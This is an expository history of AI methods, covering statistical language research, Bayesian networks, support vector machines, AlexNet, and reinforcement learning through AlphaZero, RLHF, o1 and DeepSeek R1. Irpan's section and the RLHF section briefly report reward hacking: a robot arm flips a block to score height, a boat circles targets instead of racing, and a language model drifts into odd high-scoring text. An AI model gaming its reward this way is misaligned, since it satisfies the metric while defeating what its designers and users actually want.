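Church saw the change he had helped bring about as part of a longer pattern. Language research had relied on data in the 1950s, on logic and formal grammar in the 1970s, and on data again in the 1990s. The approach seemed to switch about every twenty years, so he suggested that the 2010s might bring a return to what he called rationalism. He argued that researchers had already made the easy gains and would have to deal with the long-distance connections that n-grams missed. In translation, he expected them to use increasingly rich linguistic representations.

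His diagnosis was good, but his forecast was wrong because researchers moved beyond n-grams with neural networks that learned from data how to handle distant words. In 2016 Google replaced its statistical translation system with a neural network that translated whole sentences and used no hand-written grammar. Church and Liberman acknowledged that the next generation had rebelled as predicted, but in an unexpected direction. They also called the pendulum metaphor unfortunate, because good ideas seldom disappear and people often hold several at once.

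The forecast is an early and careful version of the argument that a dominant method must be due for replacement. Church based it on two complete swings. He also admitted that he had fitted one line in his diagram to counts of papers but had drawn the oscillation "to make a point". Relying on the past swings, he correctly predicted that the leading technique would lose its place, but he was wrong about what would come next.

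### Bayesian networks

Probability was also changing the parts of AI that had relied on rules. In the mid-1980s Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had been an expert on heuristic search, developed Bayesian networks. These are diagrams with probabilities attached, in which each point stands for something that may or may not be true and each arrow shows that one point directly influences another.

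Suppose an old car has a flat battery on 10% of mornings and, independently, an empty tank on 10%, and that it fails to start whenever it has either problem. It then fails on 19% of mornings. On those mornings, the chance of a flat battery is 10/19, or about 53%. If the driver checks and finds the tank empty, the chance of a flat battery drops back to 10%, because the empty tank already accounts for the failure. MYCIN, which added up its evidence rule by rule, had no general way to make this kind of correction.

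People could also trace how a Bayesian network had reached a conclusion, because every point and arrow had a meaning. According to the AI researcher Stuart Russell, leading figures from both the logical and the neural camps adopted probability within a few years of Pearl's 1988 book. But as the networks grew, people often had to decide what influenced what, which brought back some of the labour of expert systems, and the exact calculations could become too long to carry out. Bayesian networks are still useful where specialists understand the causes and data is scarce. Pearl has criticised the systems that overtook them as "just fitting a curve to data".

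### Why researchers preferred support vector machines

Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues developed support vector machines at Bell Labs, where Yann LeCun was building neural networks that read handwriting. Church and Liberman write that support vector machines were appealing because they seemed likely to produce better results and were easier to analyse mathematically.

A support vector machine draws a flat boundary between two classes, so on its own it would fail at exclusive-or for the same reason as a perceptron. The solution is to describe each example with extra numbers. For exclusive-or, one extra number is enough, the product of the two inputs:

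| First input | Second input | Product | First + second − 2 × product | Should the answer be "yes"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

A boundary at 0.5 now separates the cases. The product does the same job as the hidden unit that solves this problem in a neural network. But training has to determine what a hidden unit computes, while the designer of a support vector machine chooses the type of extra number beforehand. Training a support vector machine is certain to find the best solution because only the boundary remains to be learned.

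The list of these extra numbers can be vast, but the program never has to write it out. A formula called a kernel computes how similar two examples would be with the extra numbers included. However, the program may have to compare every pair of examples. For 1,000 examples there are about 500,000 pairs, which is easy, but for 1.2 million there are about 720 billion.

Around 2000 there were good reasons to prefer support vector machines to neural networks. Most collections of data were small, and training a neural network meant choosing the number of layers, the step size and the starting weights largely by trial and error. Neural networks did have one clear success in the Bell Labs digit reader, which in 1996 NCR built into commercial machines for checking cheques. But in a comparison that LeCun's own group published two years later, the best neural network misread 0.7% of a standard set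 of digits and the best support vector machine 0.8%. The support vector machine came this close without any built-in information about the layout of an image, which LeCun had designed his network around. Given those results, it was sensible to choose the method that was easier to train and understand, but it would have been a mistake to assume that the comparison would come out the same with a thousand times as much computing power.

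### Speech recognition, 2009 to 2012

Neural networks broke through in speech before they did in images. Progress in speech had been slow. In a 1997 survey, speech experts expected various achievements to be about ten years away, and in 2003 they again expected a wait of about ten years. After a third survey in 2009, its organiser concluded that the future was "generally no nearer than it has been in the past". Church and Liberman, who describe these surveys, observe that the third ten-year prediction was right.

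The same year, Geoffrey Hinton began a summer project at Microsoft to try neural networks on transcription. Within months, he and two students matched a system the company had been improving for over a decade. In 2011 Microsoft researchers reported results on recorded telephone conversations. With the same 309 hours of training data, the older method got 27.4% of the words wrong and the neural network 18.5%. The older method needed about 2,000 hours of speech to do as well.

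The neural network replaced only the part of the recogniser that matched sounds to states, while the hidden Markov model and the n-gram counts stayed in place. Engineers could therefore adopt neural networks one component at a time, and Google soon had a version running on Android phones.

### The ImageNet result of 2012

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues assembled from the web with the help of thousands of paid online workers. From 2010 they ran a yearly competition with 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories, many as similar as two breeds of terrier. A program could make five guesses about each test picture and made an error only if all five were wrong.

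| Year | System | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Winner: features designed by people, with support vector machines | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Winner: features designed by people, with support vector machines | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Runner-up: a combination of features designed by people | 26.2% |
| 2012 | Winner: AlexNet, a deep neural network | 15.3% |
| 2015 | Winner: a neural network with 152 layers | 3.6% |

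Vision researchers had spent years refining features, which are measurements such as the directions of the edges in each part of a picture. Their programs learned only how to sort pictures by these measurements. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, the best of these programs did no better than the previous year's winner. AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky built with Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, learned its features from the pixels and made about 40% fewer errors than the runner-up (15.3% against 26.2%). The winning entry averaged several networks, some also trained on other ImageNet pictures. Without those pictures, the error rate was 16.4%, so the extra data accounts for little of the lead.

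### What had changed since the 1980s

AlexNet was a convolutional network, a type that LeCun had developed in the 1980s, and it was still trained by backpropagation. In such a network, a unit that detects a small pattern, such as an edge, applies the same weights at every position in the picture. This helps the network recognise a shape wherever it appears, which Rosenblatt's perceptron couldn't do. The design also needs fewer weights per unit. A detector in AlexNet's first layer has 363, whereas a unit connected to the entire picture would need 150,528.

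LeCun's digit reader of 1998 had about 60,000 weights and learned from 60,000 small black-and-white images, while AlexNet had about 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million colour photographs. A network of that size can memorise a small collection, so AlexNet would have been of little use without a dataset like ImageNet.

Computing power had changed even more. Jeff Dean, who later led Google's AI research, wrote an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training neural networks with many processors at once, convinced that 64 of them would be enough for more interesting problems. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, he estimates that those problems actually required about a million times the power of a 1990 computer, which became available from around 2008. Graphics processors, chips for drawing video games, provided much of the final increase because they perform many multiplications at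 the same time. One group reported in 2004 that such a chip ran a neural network nearly 20 times faster than an ordinary processor, and another reported speed-ups of up to 72.6 times in 2008. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in five or six days on two gaming cards. At similar ratios, an ordinary processor would have taken between four months and more than a year, too long for a student to try one idea after another.

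The third change was in training techniques. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of each unit it passes through, and the smooth units of the 1980s have a slope of at most 0.25. Over seven layers, these slopes alone shrink the signal to at most 1/16,384 of its size, so the early layers hardly learn. AlexNet used units that pass on any positive total unchanged and turn negative totals into 0. Their slope is 1 whenever they are active, so it doesn't shrink the signal. Krizhevsky also used dropout, a technique from Hinton's group that switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step. Because no unit can depend on particular other units, the network memorises less of its training data.

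Both techniques needed only mathematics that was available in 1986. But it was hard to discover that a unit trains better in a large network before anyone could train one. In a talk that Church and Liberman quote, LeCun argued that people "will find ways to dismiss good ideas" when hardware is slow and software is hard to get.

### How the field converted

The organisers announced the 2012 result at a computer vision conference in October. A vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that the room was packed and that leading figures objected that the method couldn't recognise objects. Somebody asked whether the network could cope when an object moved in the picture. According to this witness, Krizhevsky didn't understand the question, and LeCun stood up to answer it for him. Li then asked LeCun whether these models were really so different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and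 LeCun replied that they were exactly the same.

The witness was speaking more than five years later and got some details wrong. He remembered 100 million weights instead of 60 million, and misremembered the winning error rate as 17%. But his explanation of the shock is convincing. Vision researchers thought they should be able to say why each part of a system was there, and a doctoral student had beaten ten years of their careful work with a system nobody could explain.

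Cardon and colleagues argue that AI shifted towards learning machines through a fight between rival communities over what an intelligent machine should look like. In their view, one side managed to redefine the machine's parts and goals, and the shift didn't depend on one scientific model being more valid than another. ImageNet only partly fits this argument. The losing teams had accepted the competition and its scoring before they lost, and the margin was too large to attribute to rhetoric. The argument better fits the decision years earlier to value a low error rate over an explanation. Without that agreement, the vision researchers could have treated AlexNet as an interesting machine that didn't answer their questions.

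Most of them adopted deep neural networks within two years, and by 2014 nearly all ImageNet entries were deep networks. Google bought a small company that Hinton had formed with Krizhevsky and Sutskever, and Facebook hired LeCun to run a new laboratory. A former vision researcher told Gururaja and colleagues that every other paper seemed to take a network already trained on ImageNet and adjust it for a new set of images. According to Dean, researchers posted more than 32 times as many machine learning papers online in 2018 as in 2009.

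Software made the change harder to reverse. One language researcher remembered spending about 90% of the time rewriting other people's programs before free packages such as Google's TensorFlow (2015) and PyTorch (2016) appeared. The packages made neural networks easy to build, so other methods took more work than neural networks did. Some interviewees called the result a monoculture in which researchers had abandoned every other approach, and one said that a paper breaking with it would get bad reviews. A method's share of papers is therefore a poor measure of its merit once everyone has the same tools, because part of that share comes from convenience.

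Mainstream AI researchers were slow to notice the rise of neural networks. Neural network researchers had held their own conference since 1987, and by the 2010s it was much larger than the main American AI conference. When Wooldridge invited machine learning specialists to help choose papers for Europe's main AI conference in 2011, few were interested, according to Communications of the ACM. Machine learning specialists had avoided the name "artificial intelligence" since the collapse of expert systems, and many adopted it only after their methods had become dominant.

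### Was statistical learning overturned?

There is a reasonable case that deep learning overturned statistical learning. The statisticians of the 1990s wrote down explicit assumptions about probability and preferred methods they could analyse, and deep learning researchers gave up much of both. Church and Liberman describe a history of language research in which logic and then probability faded into the background, and they treat neural networks as a return to an older idea, learning by association. In computer vision, designing features had been a career with its own literature and experts, and it stopped being one within a few years.

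But a neural network also estimates its parameters from data, the defining feature of statistical learning. AlexNet competed on the same images and by the same measure as its rivals, and in speech recognition, engineers could replace one component with a neural network and keep the others. The 2012 result overturned support vector machines and hand-designed features as the leading techniques in vision and revived neural networks, but it was a change within statistical learning.

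The deeper break in this period came around 1990, when language researchers switched from writing grammars to counting words. They committed themselves both to learning from data and to particular methods of doing it. The general approach still looked sound in 2018, after n-grams and support vector machines had lost their lead. Both methods are still useful, support vector machines when there are only a few hundred examples and n-gram counts when a program has to be small and fast.

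## Reinforcement learning as the path to general intelligence, 1988 to today

Support vector machines and AlexNet learned from examples labeled with the right answer. Nobody can supply a right answer for every movement of a robot or every move of a long game, and animals learn to move without one. Reinforcement learning needs only a numerical reward. Some of its leading researchers came to believe that a powerful enough learner would develop all the abilities people call intelligence from reward alone.

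### Temporal-difference learning

Rewards often come long after the actions that earned them. Someone who wins a game after 60 moves can't tell from the result alone which moves were good. In 1988 the computer scientist Richard Sutton published a general way of dealing with this, temporal-difference learning. Arthur Samuel had used a similar idea in the 1950s, in a program at IBM that played draughts. The learner keeps an estimate of the reward it can expect from each situation and corrects that estimate after every step, without waiting for the end:

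new V(s) = V(s) + α × [r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimate for the present situation, V(s′) is the estimate for the next one, and r is the reward received on the way. α is the step size, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the program's original estimate and its estimate one step later.

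Suppose a game goes from position A to position B and then ends in a win, which is worth 1. Both estimates start at 0.5, the step size is 0.5, and γ is 1.

| Game | Step | Calculation | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | 0.5 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.5 − 0.5) | A = 0.5 |
| 1 | B to a win | 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 + 0 − 0.5) | B = 0.75 |
| 2 | A to B | 0.5 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.75 − 0.5) | A = 0.625 |
| 2 | B to a win | 0.75 + 0.5 × (1 + 0 − 0.75) | B = 0.875 |

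The win raises the estimate for B in the first game and for A in the second. Now suppose that in a third game the player reaches B, blunders and loses. The estimate for A still rises, to 0.75, because the program adjusts it toward the estimate B had before the blunder. Only B's estimate falls. If the program had corrected both positions by the final result, it would have lowered A's estimate because of a mistake the player made later.

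The program usually plays the move that leads to the highest estimate, but occasionally tries another in case it is better.

Temporal-difference learning gained support from biology in 1997, when Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared it with recordings from monkeys' dopamine cells. The cells fired strongly at an unexpected reward, didn't react to one the animal had learned to predict, and went quiet when a predicted reward failed to arrive. The temporal-difference error behaves the same way.

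### From backgammon to Go

Gerald Tesauro of IBM combined temporal-difference learning with a neural network in TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from 1992. The network estimated the chance of winning from each position, including positions that had not come up in training, and learned by playing against itself. After 1.5 million games, a version that also looked a little way ahead lost to the expert Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. That version used some hand-designed descriptions of the board, but an earlier version without them had already matched the best backgammon programs.

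Researchers had trouble repeating this in other games. Backgammon suits the method unusually well because the dice push the learner into a wide range of positions even when it always plays the move it rates highest. In the textbook *Learning to Play*, whose preface dates from 2020, Plaat (2026) recalls that most games researchers thought neural networks were too slow and too inaccurate to be useful, and that many master's theses by students who tried them anyway had confirmed this.

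DeepMind changed skeptics' minds about reinforcement learning in 2013 with a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. For the fuller results it published in 2015, the company used the same network design and settings for 49 games, training a fresh copy on each. The program reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of them. It scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull before earning any points.

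Go was much harder than chess for a search program because it has about 250 possible moves a turn instead of 30, which gives nearly 4 billion sequences of four turns. To build AlphaGo, DeepMind first trained a network to imitate strong human players, using about 30 million positions from their games. It then improved the network by reinforcement learning, in games against earlier versions of itself, and trained a second network to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, the first network selected moves to examine, the second evaluated the resulting positions, and a search procedure spent most of its time on the moves that were scoring well.

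In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1. Plaat writes that experts had thought even grandmaster level was at least ten years away. Sequoia Capital's *From AlphaGo to AGI* highlights two moves from the match against Lee. In the second game, AlphaGo played move 37, which DeepMind estimated a human would play about once in 10,000 times. In the fourth, Lee played move 78, after which AlphaGo misjudged the position and lost.

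DeepMind then stopped training on human games. AlphaZero, from 2017, starts with the rules and a network that plays at random. For each move, it runs a search guided by the network, which usually finds better moves than the network would alone. After the game, the program adjusts the network to match the search's choices more closely and to predict the actual winner. Each improvement to the network also improves the next search. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, then among the strongest conventional programs, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. It examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish.

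OpenAI tried reinforcement learning on Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight in real time and see only part of the map. In April 2019 its program, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions, OG, in both games they played. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. The players could choose from only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

### "Reward is enough"

The same general recipe had produced these results in quite different games, so it was reasonable to ask how far it would go. David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo, gave the boldest answer with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton in *Reward Is Enough* (2021). The paper proposed that perception, memory, language and social understanding, which other researchers tended to treat as separate problems with their own goals, could all arise from the pursuit of a single reward in a rich enough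 environment.

"Reward Is Enough" uses a squirrel as an example. To avoid hunger, a squirrel has to recognise nuts, control its body, remember where it buried its food, allow for the seasons and deal with other squirrels that steal. A squirrel that did all this well would need most of the abilities that researchers study one at a time, even though nobody had set them as goals. Likewise, a robot whose only goal is to keep a kitchen clean would benefit from understanding what people say, because they can tell it when they plan to cook.

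The paper contains no experiments or proofs. Its argument shows that a good enough reward-seeker would have these abilities. That is easier to accept than the claim that a learning program would acquire them in a practical amount of time. Silver and his co-authors conjectured that a powerful enough learner would do so, but said they couldn't guarantee how much experience it would need. Evolution, a loosely comparable process, took several billion years.

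### Why success in games didn't spread

The games record itself gives an idea of the amount of experience involved.

| System | Experience used in training |
|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | 1.5 million games |
| DeepMind's Atari program | About 38 days of play for each game; the human tester had two hours' practice |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 44 million games |
| OpenAI Five | About 45,000 years of play |

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours because DeepMind ran the games on 5,000 specialised chips. A person playing one game an hour, day and night, would need about 5,000 years. This method only works if a computer can simulate the task perfectly and start again after every failure. A warehouse robot can't practise for 5,000 years, and a simulated warehouse will differ from the real one in ways the robot may come to rely on.

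Alex Irpan, who worked on robot learning at Google, collected these difficulties in a 2018 essay, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. At the time, the best method for Atari games needed about 83 hours of play to match typical human scores, while people pick up most of the games within minutes. Results also depended on luck. Three of his ten runs failed on a standard beginner's exercise, keeping a pendulum upright, although the runs differed only in their random starting numbers.

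Irpan's best examples were of programs that earned reward without doing what their designers wanted. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm learned to turn the red block upside down instead. In a boat-racing game, OpenAI's program learned to circle through the same few targets because this scored more points than finishing the race. Go avoids this problem because a program can be rewarded for winning, which is exactly what its designers want.

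Skills also transferred poorly. In 2017 researchers at the company Vicarious tested a program that had mastered the Atari game *Breakout*, and its performance collapsed when they moved the player's paddle slightly up the screen. Even at Go, programs' skill was less general than it looked. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program built on AlphaZero's methods, by slowly surrounding groups of its stones in a pattern that it failed to recognise as dangerous. The tactic exploited a weakness that another computer program had discovered, and it seldom works against human players.

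Yann LeCun objected more generally that rewards provide too little information. In a 2016 lecture he compared intelligence to a cake, in which learning to predict raw data was the cake itself, learning from labelled examples the icing, and reinforcement learning the cherry. A reward is a single number that may arrive only once in a long attempt, whereas a system learning to predict video gets millions of numbers every second to check its predictions against. A system that has to discover how the world works from rewards alone will therefore learn very slowly. It would do better to learn most of this by prediction and use reinforcement learning for the last part.

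Irpan still thought reinforcement learning could work, and he listed conditions that help: experience is easy to generate in large amounts, the learner can play against itself, and the reward is clear and hard to cheat. Seven years later, laboratories were applying the method on a huge scale to mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

### How the method returned inside language models

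A language model that has only been pre-trained continues text, and the most likely continuation of a question may be another question. People can easily tell a helpful answer from an unhelpful one, but they can't write the difference down as a formula. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a system could learn from people's judgments instead. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better clip in each pair. About 900 choices, made in less than an hour, were enough to teach the robot a backflip.

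For a language model, people compare two answers to the same request. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that fits their choices:

probability that people prefer the first answer = 1/(1 + e^−(first score − second score))

With scores of 2 and 1, the reward model predicts that 73% of people would prefer the first answer. If the person chose the second, training moves the scores closer together. Once the reward model predicts people's choices fairly well, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts far from its original way of writing. Otherwise it would produce odd text that scores well but reads badly, much like the boat going in circles.

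OpenAI published the results as InstructGPT in 2022 and used nearly the same procedure for ChatGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest model, this use of reinforcement learning took less than 2% as much computation as pre-training GPT-3, which is consistent with LeCun's comparison of reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake.

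In the second form of training, a program judges the answers instead of a person. It can check the final number in a mathematics problem or run code to see whether it passes its tests. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, learned this way to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. It averaged 74% on a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, while the company's earlier model GPT-4o averaged 12%.

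OpenAI kept the details secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025 with its R1 model. For each problem, the language model writes a group of answers. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The program subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If one answer in four is correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes every word of the correct answer slightly more likely and every word of the wrong ones slightly less likely.

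DeepSeek first tried this on a pre-trained model without training it on worked examples from people. The model's score on the same exam rose from about 16% to more than 70%, and it began to recheck its own steps without being instructed to. Its output also mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read, so the company added some worked examples when it trained the released version.

The procedure is crude because it rewards every step of a successful answer, including the mistaken ones. According to the notes for Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, thinks reinforcement learning is terrible, "but everything else is much worse".

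### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

If all four answers in a group are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from them. Reinforcement learning can therefore start only with problems the model already solves occasionally. This raised the suspicion that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model gained in pre-training.

Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested the suspicion in 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was correct. A model with a 2% chance per attempt will succeed at least once in 128 attempts about 92% of the time, so the measure detects abilities that a single attempt would usually miss. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then solved more problems when given dozens or hundreds.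 Training seemed to have made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, while narrowing the range of approaches they tried.

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a mathematical model from Alibaba's Qwen family with random rewards, and its score on a standard test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 with correct rewards. Even with correct rewards, then, most of the gain can't have come from information in the reward. But random rewards hardly helped models from other companies, so the result reflects Qwen's pre-training more than the method in general. It also casts doubt on other studies that used only Qwen models.

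Two results suggest the opposite. Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When they counted only correct answers with sound reasoning, the trained model kept its lead no matter how many attempts both models had. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual, on logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. On some puzzles, the original model failed every attempt, while the trained model solved nearly all of them.

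A controlled experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in December 2025 may explain the disagreement. Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue built artificial arithmetic problems so that they knew exactly what each model had seen in pre-training. Reinforcement learning added real ability when the problems were just beyond what the model could already do, but little when they were easy or far out of reach. It could also extend a model's skill to a type of situation only if the model had seen at least a little of it in pre-training.

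The evidence therefore suggests that reinforcement learning extends the abilities a model gained in pre-training, rather than only refining them. Nobody has yet used it to train a language model from scratch, as DeepMind did with a chess program.

### Jerry Tworek's change of view

Jerry Tworek led the work on o1 and its successor o3 at OpenAI, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium. Miliard dolarów na start* (2026), so his doubts come from experience with the method at its largest scale. In an interview transcribed by 许, in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*, he recalls that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the whole staff in early 2019 that the plan was to train a huge generative model on all the data they could get, and then train it with reinforcement learning. Tworek began thinking about the second step as soon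 as GPT-3 was in training. For a long time his team's attempts brought no large gains. Once they saw a faint sign of success, research leader Jakub Pachocki gave them more processors to see how far the method would go.

*离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, describes Tworek as a former reinforcement learning "maximalist" who thought in 2024 that AGI might arrive in 2025. He left OpenAI in January 2026. He said in a podcast interview, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, that he had at first expected scaled-up reinforcement learning to lead directly to AGI. He now thought AGI would also require perception through several senses and continual learning, which goes on after a model's release. He still expected AGI by 2029.

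His main reason was that a model that gets stuck has no good way to change what it knows in response to the failure. "If they fail, you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly," he said in another interview, quoted in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*. According to 机器之心, he also noticed that researchers were designing training tasks and tests with the same abilities in mind, so scores kept rising while users brought vaguer problems that fitted neither. He came to see trial and error as only one way of learning from experience. It resembles how people learn to kick a ball, but someone learning mathematics may read a definition and think about it until it makes sense, without a reward or thousands of repetitions.

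His forecast was narrower than the claim in *Reward Is Enough*. Tworek thought reinforcement learning was the last piece missing from a pre-trained model, whereas Silver and Sutton thought it might produce everything. He also did not conclude that the method had stopped working. According to an unsigned summary of one interview, Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), he said that models keep improving at whatever they are trained for, but doubted how well they do at anything else.

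According to that summary, his testimony is valuable because he had "no product to sell and no position to defend". But the next day Rzeczpospolita reported that his new company, then a few weeks old, was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion to build models that keep learning. This doesn't make him wrong, and he had an equally strong interest in the opposite view while at OpenAI. Other insiders disagree with him. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, argues in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that transformers, large-scale pre-training and reasoning are the three parts AGI needs. Reinforcement learning has also moved from mathematics and coding contests into "messy real-world work", according to the notes for The MAD Podcast's *Why AI Progress Suddenly Feels Real* (2026), an interview with OpenAI's Yann Dubois.

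### A training stage, for now

Reinforcement learning was never the dominant method in AI as a whole. For a few years after AlphaGo it was the most prestigious route to general intelligence, particularly at DeepMind and OpenAI, but most deep learning research and nearly all commercial systems relied on prediction and labelled examples. It then became part of how language models are trained. This meets the strict test of absorption, because a model like o1 would lose most of its skill at long problems without reinforcement learning.

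AlphaGo was trained first to imitate people and then to learn from reward, an order that OpenAI and DeepSeek later adopted. AlphaZero could skip imitation because the rules of chess and Go provide a perfect simulator and a perfect reward. Neither exists for writing a contract or consoling a friend, so models that do such things still begin by training on human text.

LeCun was right about that order, though reinforcement learning's share of training has grown. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". If that share keeps rising, it may become hard to say which training stage the system is built on.

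### The reply from Sutton and Silver

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that reinforcement learning will play a larger role than it does now. They think training on human data is running into its limits, and that the next advances will come from agents that learn mostly from their own actions over months or years. Rewards would come from measurable effects in the world. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, whereas today's models learn from a rater's opinion of their advice. Silver and Sutton think a system that learns from raters can't easily discover ideas better than those the raters can recognise.

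Their best evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by trial and error, with software checking each step. In 2024 it helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This supports their point that AI can go beyond human examples, but AlphaProof, like AlphaGo, worked in a field where results can be checked perfectly.

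Sutton makes the same observation in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, saying that AlphaGo and mathematical systems could plan because people already knew how each move changes the situation. He says there are no examples of a system that learns for itself how the world responds and then plans with that knowledge. This is too strong, because DeepMind's MuZero did so in 2019 for Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules. In the same conversation, his colleague Khurram Javed makes the narrower claim that no system plans with abstractions it has discovered for itself. MuZero predicted one move at a time, whereas a person planning a trip thinks about the flight and not each step to the airport.

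Sutton also objects that a language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it never learns from its own experience in the sense he means. In his view, engineers have applied reinforcement learning to current models only as a final stage of training, in short episodes and on problems they chose themselves. He estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

Sutton and Silver may not have the same test in mind. Sutton regards any simulation as tiny compared with the real world, and wants agents to learn from the world itself. Silver has left DeepMind to found a company, as Kahn reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026). Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, describes in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* a system that would learn without pre-training or imitation, "in a world built to teach it". That world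 would presumably be a simulation that people would have to build.

Nobody has yet run the experiment that *Reward Is Enough* calls for. If Silver's system learned to reason about science without human text, that would be very strong evidence for the paper's claim. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the paper set no limit on how much experience the learner might need.

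## Two opposite lessons drawn in 2019

By the end of 2018, deep learning had led AI research for about six years. In early 2019, two short articles drew nearly opposite lessons from the history of the field. A magazine study published in January suggested that leading techniques rarely last much longer than a decade, so deep learning might soon lose its lead. In March, Richard Sutton argued that the field has moved in one direction, towards methods that use more computation and less human knowledge.

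### The study of 16,625 abstracts

Researchers post papers on arXiv, a free online archive, often before a journal or conference accepts them. Hao (2019) downloaded the abstract of every paper in the archive's AI section up to November 2018 and tracked how often particular words appeared each year. MIT Technology Review published the analysis as *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*.

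She found three trends. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, machine learning took over from knowledge-based systems, which include expert systems. Words such as "logic", "constraint" and "rule" declined most, while "data", "network" and "performance" grew most. From the early 2010s, neural networks gained popularity relative to other machine-learning methods. In the last few years of the sample, mentions of reinforcement learning rose quickly.

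Hao acknowledged that the AI section goes back only to 1993 and contains a fraction of the field's work. For the longer history, she asked Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington, who said that ideas compete heatedly every decade until "a switch flips" and everyone converges on one of them.

Domingos's best evidence is that insiders had badly misjudged what would come next. In 2011, he recalled, anyone who predicted that deep learning would soon be on the front pages would have seemed to be "smoking something really strong". Researchers who trained programs on labelled examples used to make fun of reinforcement learning. Many of the techniques of the past 25 years date from the 1950s and have gone in and out of favour since, so a technique's unpopularity is a poor guide to its future, and its popularity may be too. Domingos expected the 2020s to bring another change. Hao wrote only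 that the era of deep learning "may soon come to an end", though Futurism's headline was *The Era of Deep Learning Is Coming to an End*. She added that deep learning's successor could be an older technique or an entirely new one.

### Did each technique rule its decade?

Hao's article assigns a ruling technique to each period, but not all of them had most of the field's papers, money and prestige.

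| Period | Technique on the list | Was it dominant? |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s and 1960s | Neural networks | No. They had publicity and many publications, but symbolic AI had most of the money |
| 1970s | Various symbolic approaches | Yes |
| 1980s | Knowledge-based systems | Yes, but these were also symbolic |
| 1990s | Bayesian networks | No. They were one of several competing methods |
| 2000s | Support vector machines | Doubtful. They were very popular, but had strong rivals |
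| 2010s | Neural networks | Yes, from about 2013 |

Only the last three rows can be checked against the abstracts, and Hao's findings don't fit two of them. She reports "steady competition" between Bayesian networks, support vector machines and other methods throughout the 1990s and 2000s. Her word counts also show the main shift away from knowledge-based systems around 2000, ten years after the list's date for Bayesian networks becoming dominant.

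Another flaw in the archive, which Hao doesn't mention, is that some old papers entered it very late. A conference on uncertainty in AI, where Bayesian networks were a central topic, added decades of its work in bulk. The archive received Kanal and Lemmer's *Proceedings of the First Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (1985)* and *UAI 1995 Proceedings* in April 2013, and *UAI 2005 Proceedings* in August 2012. If Hao dated papers by their arrival, as her charts suggest, some of the Bayesian research of the 1990s is counted in the 2010s.

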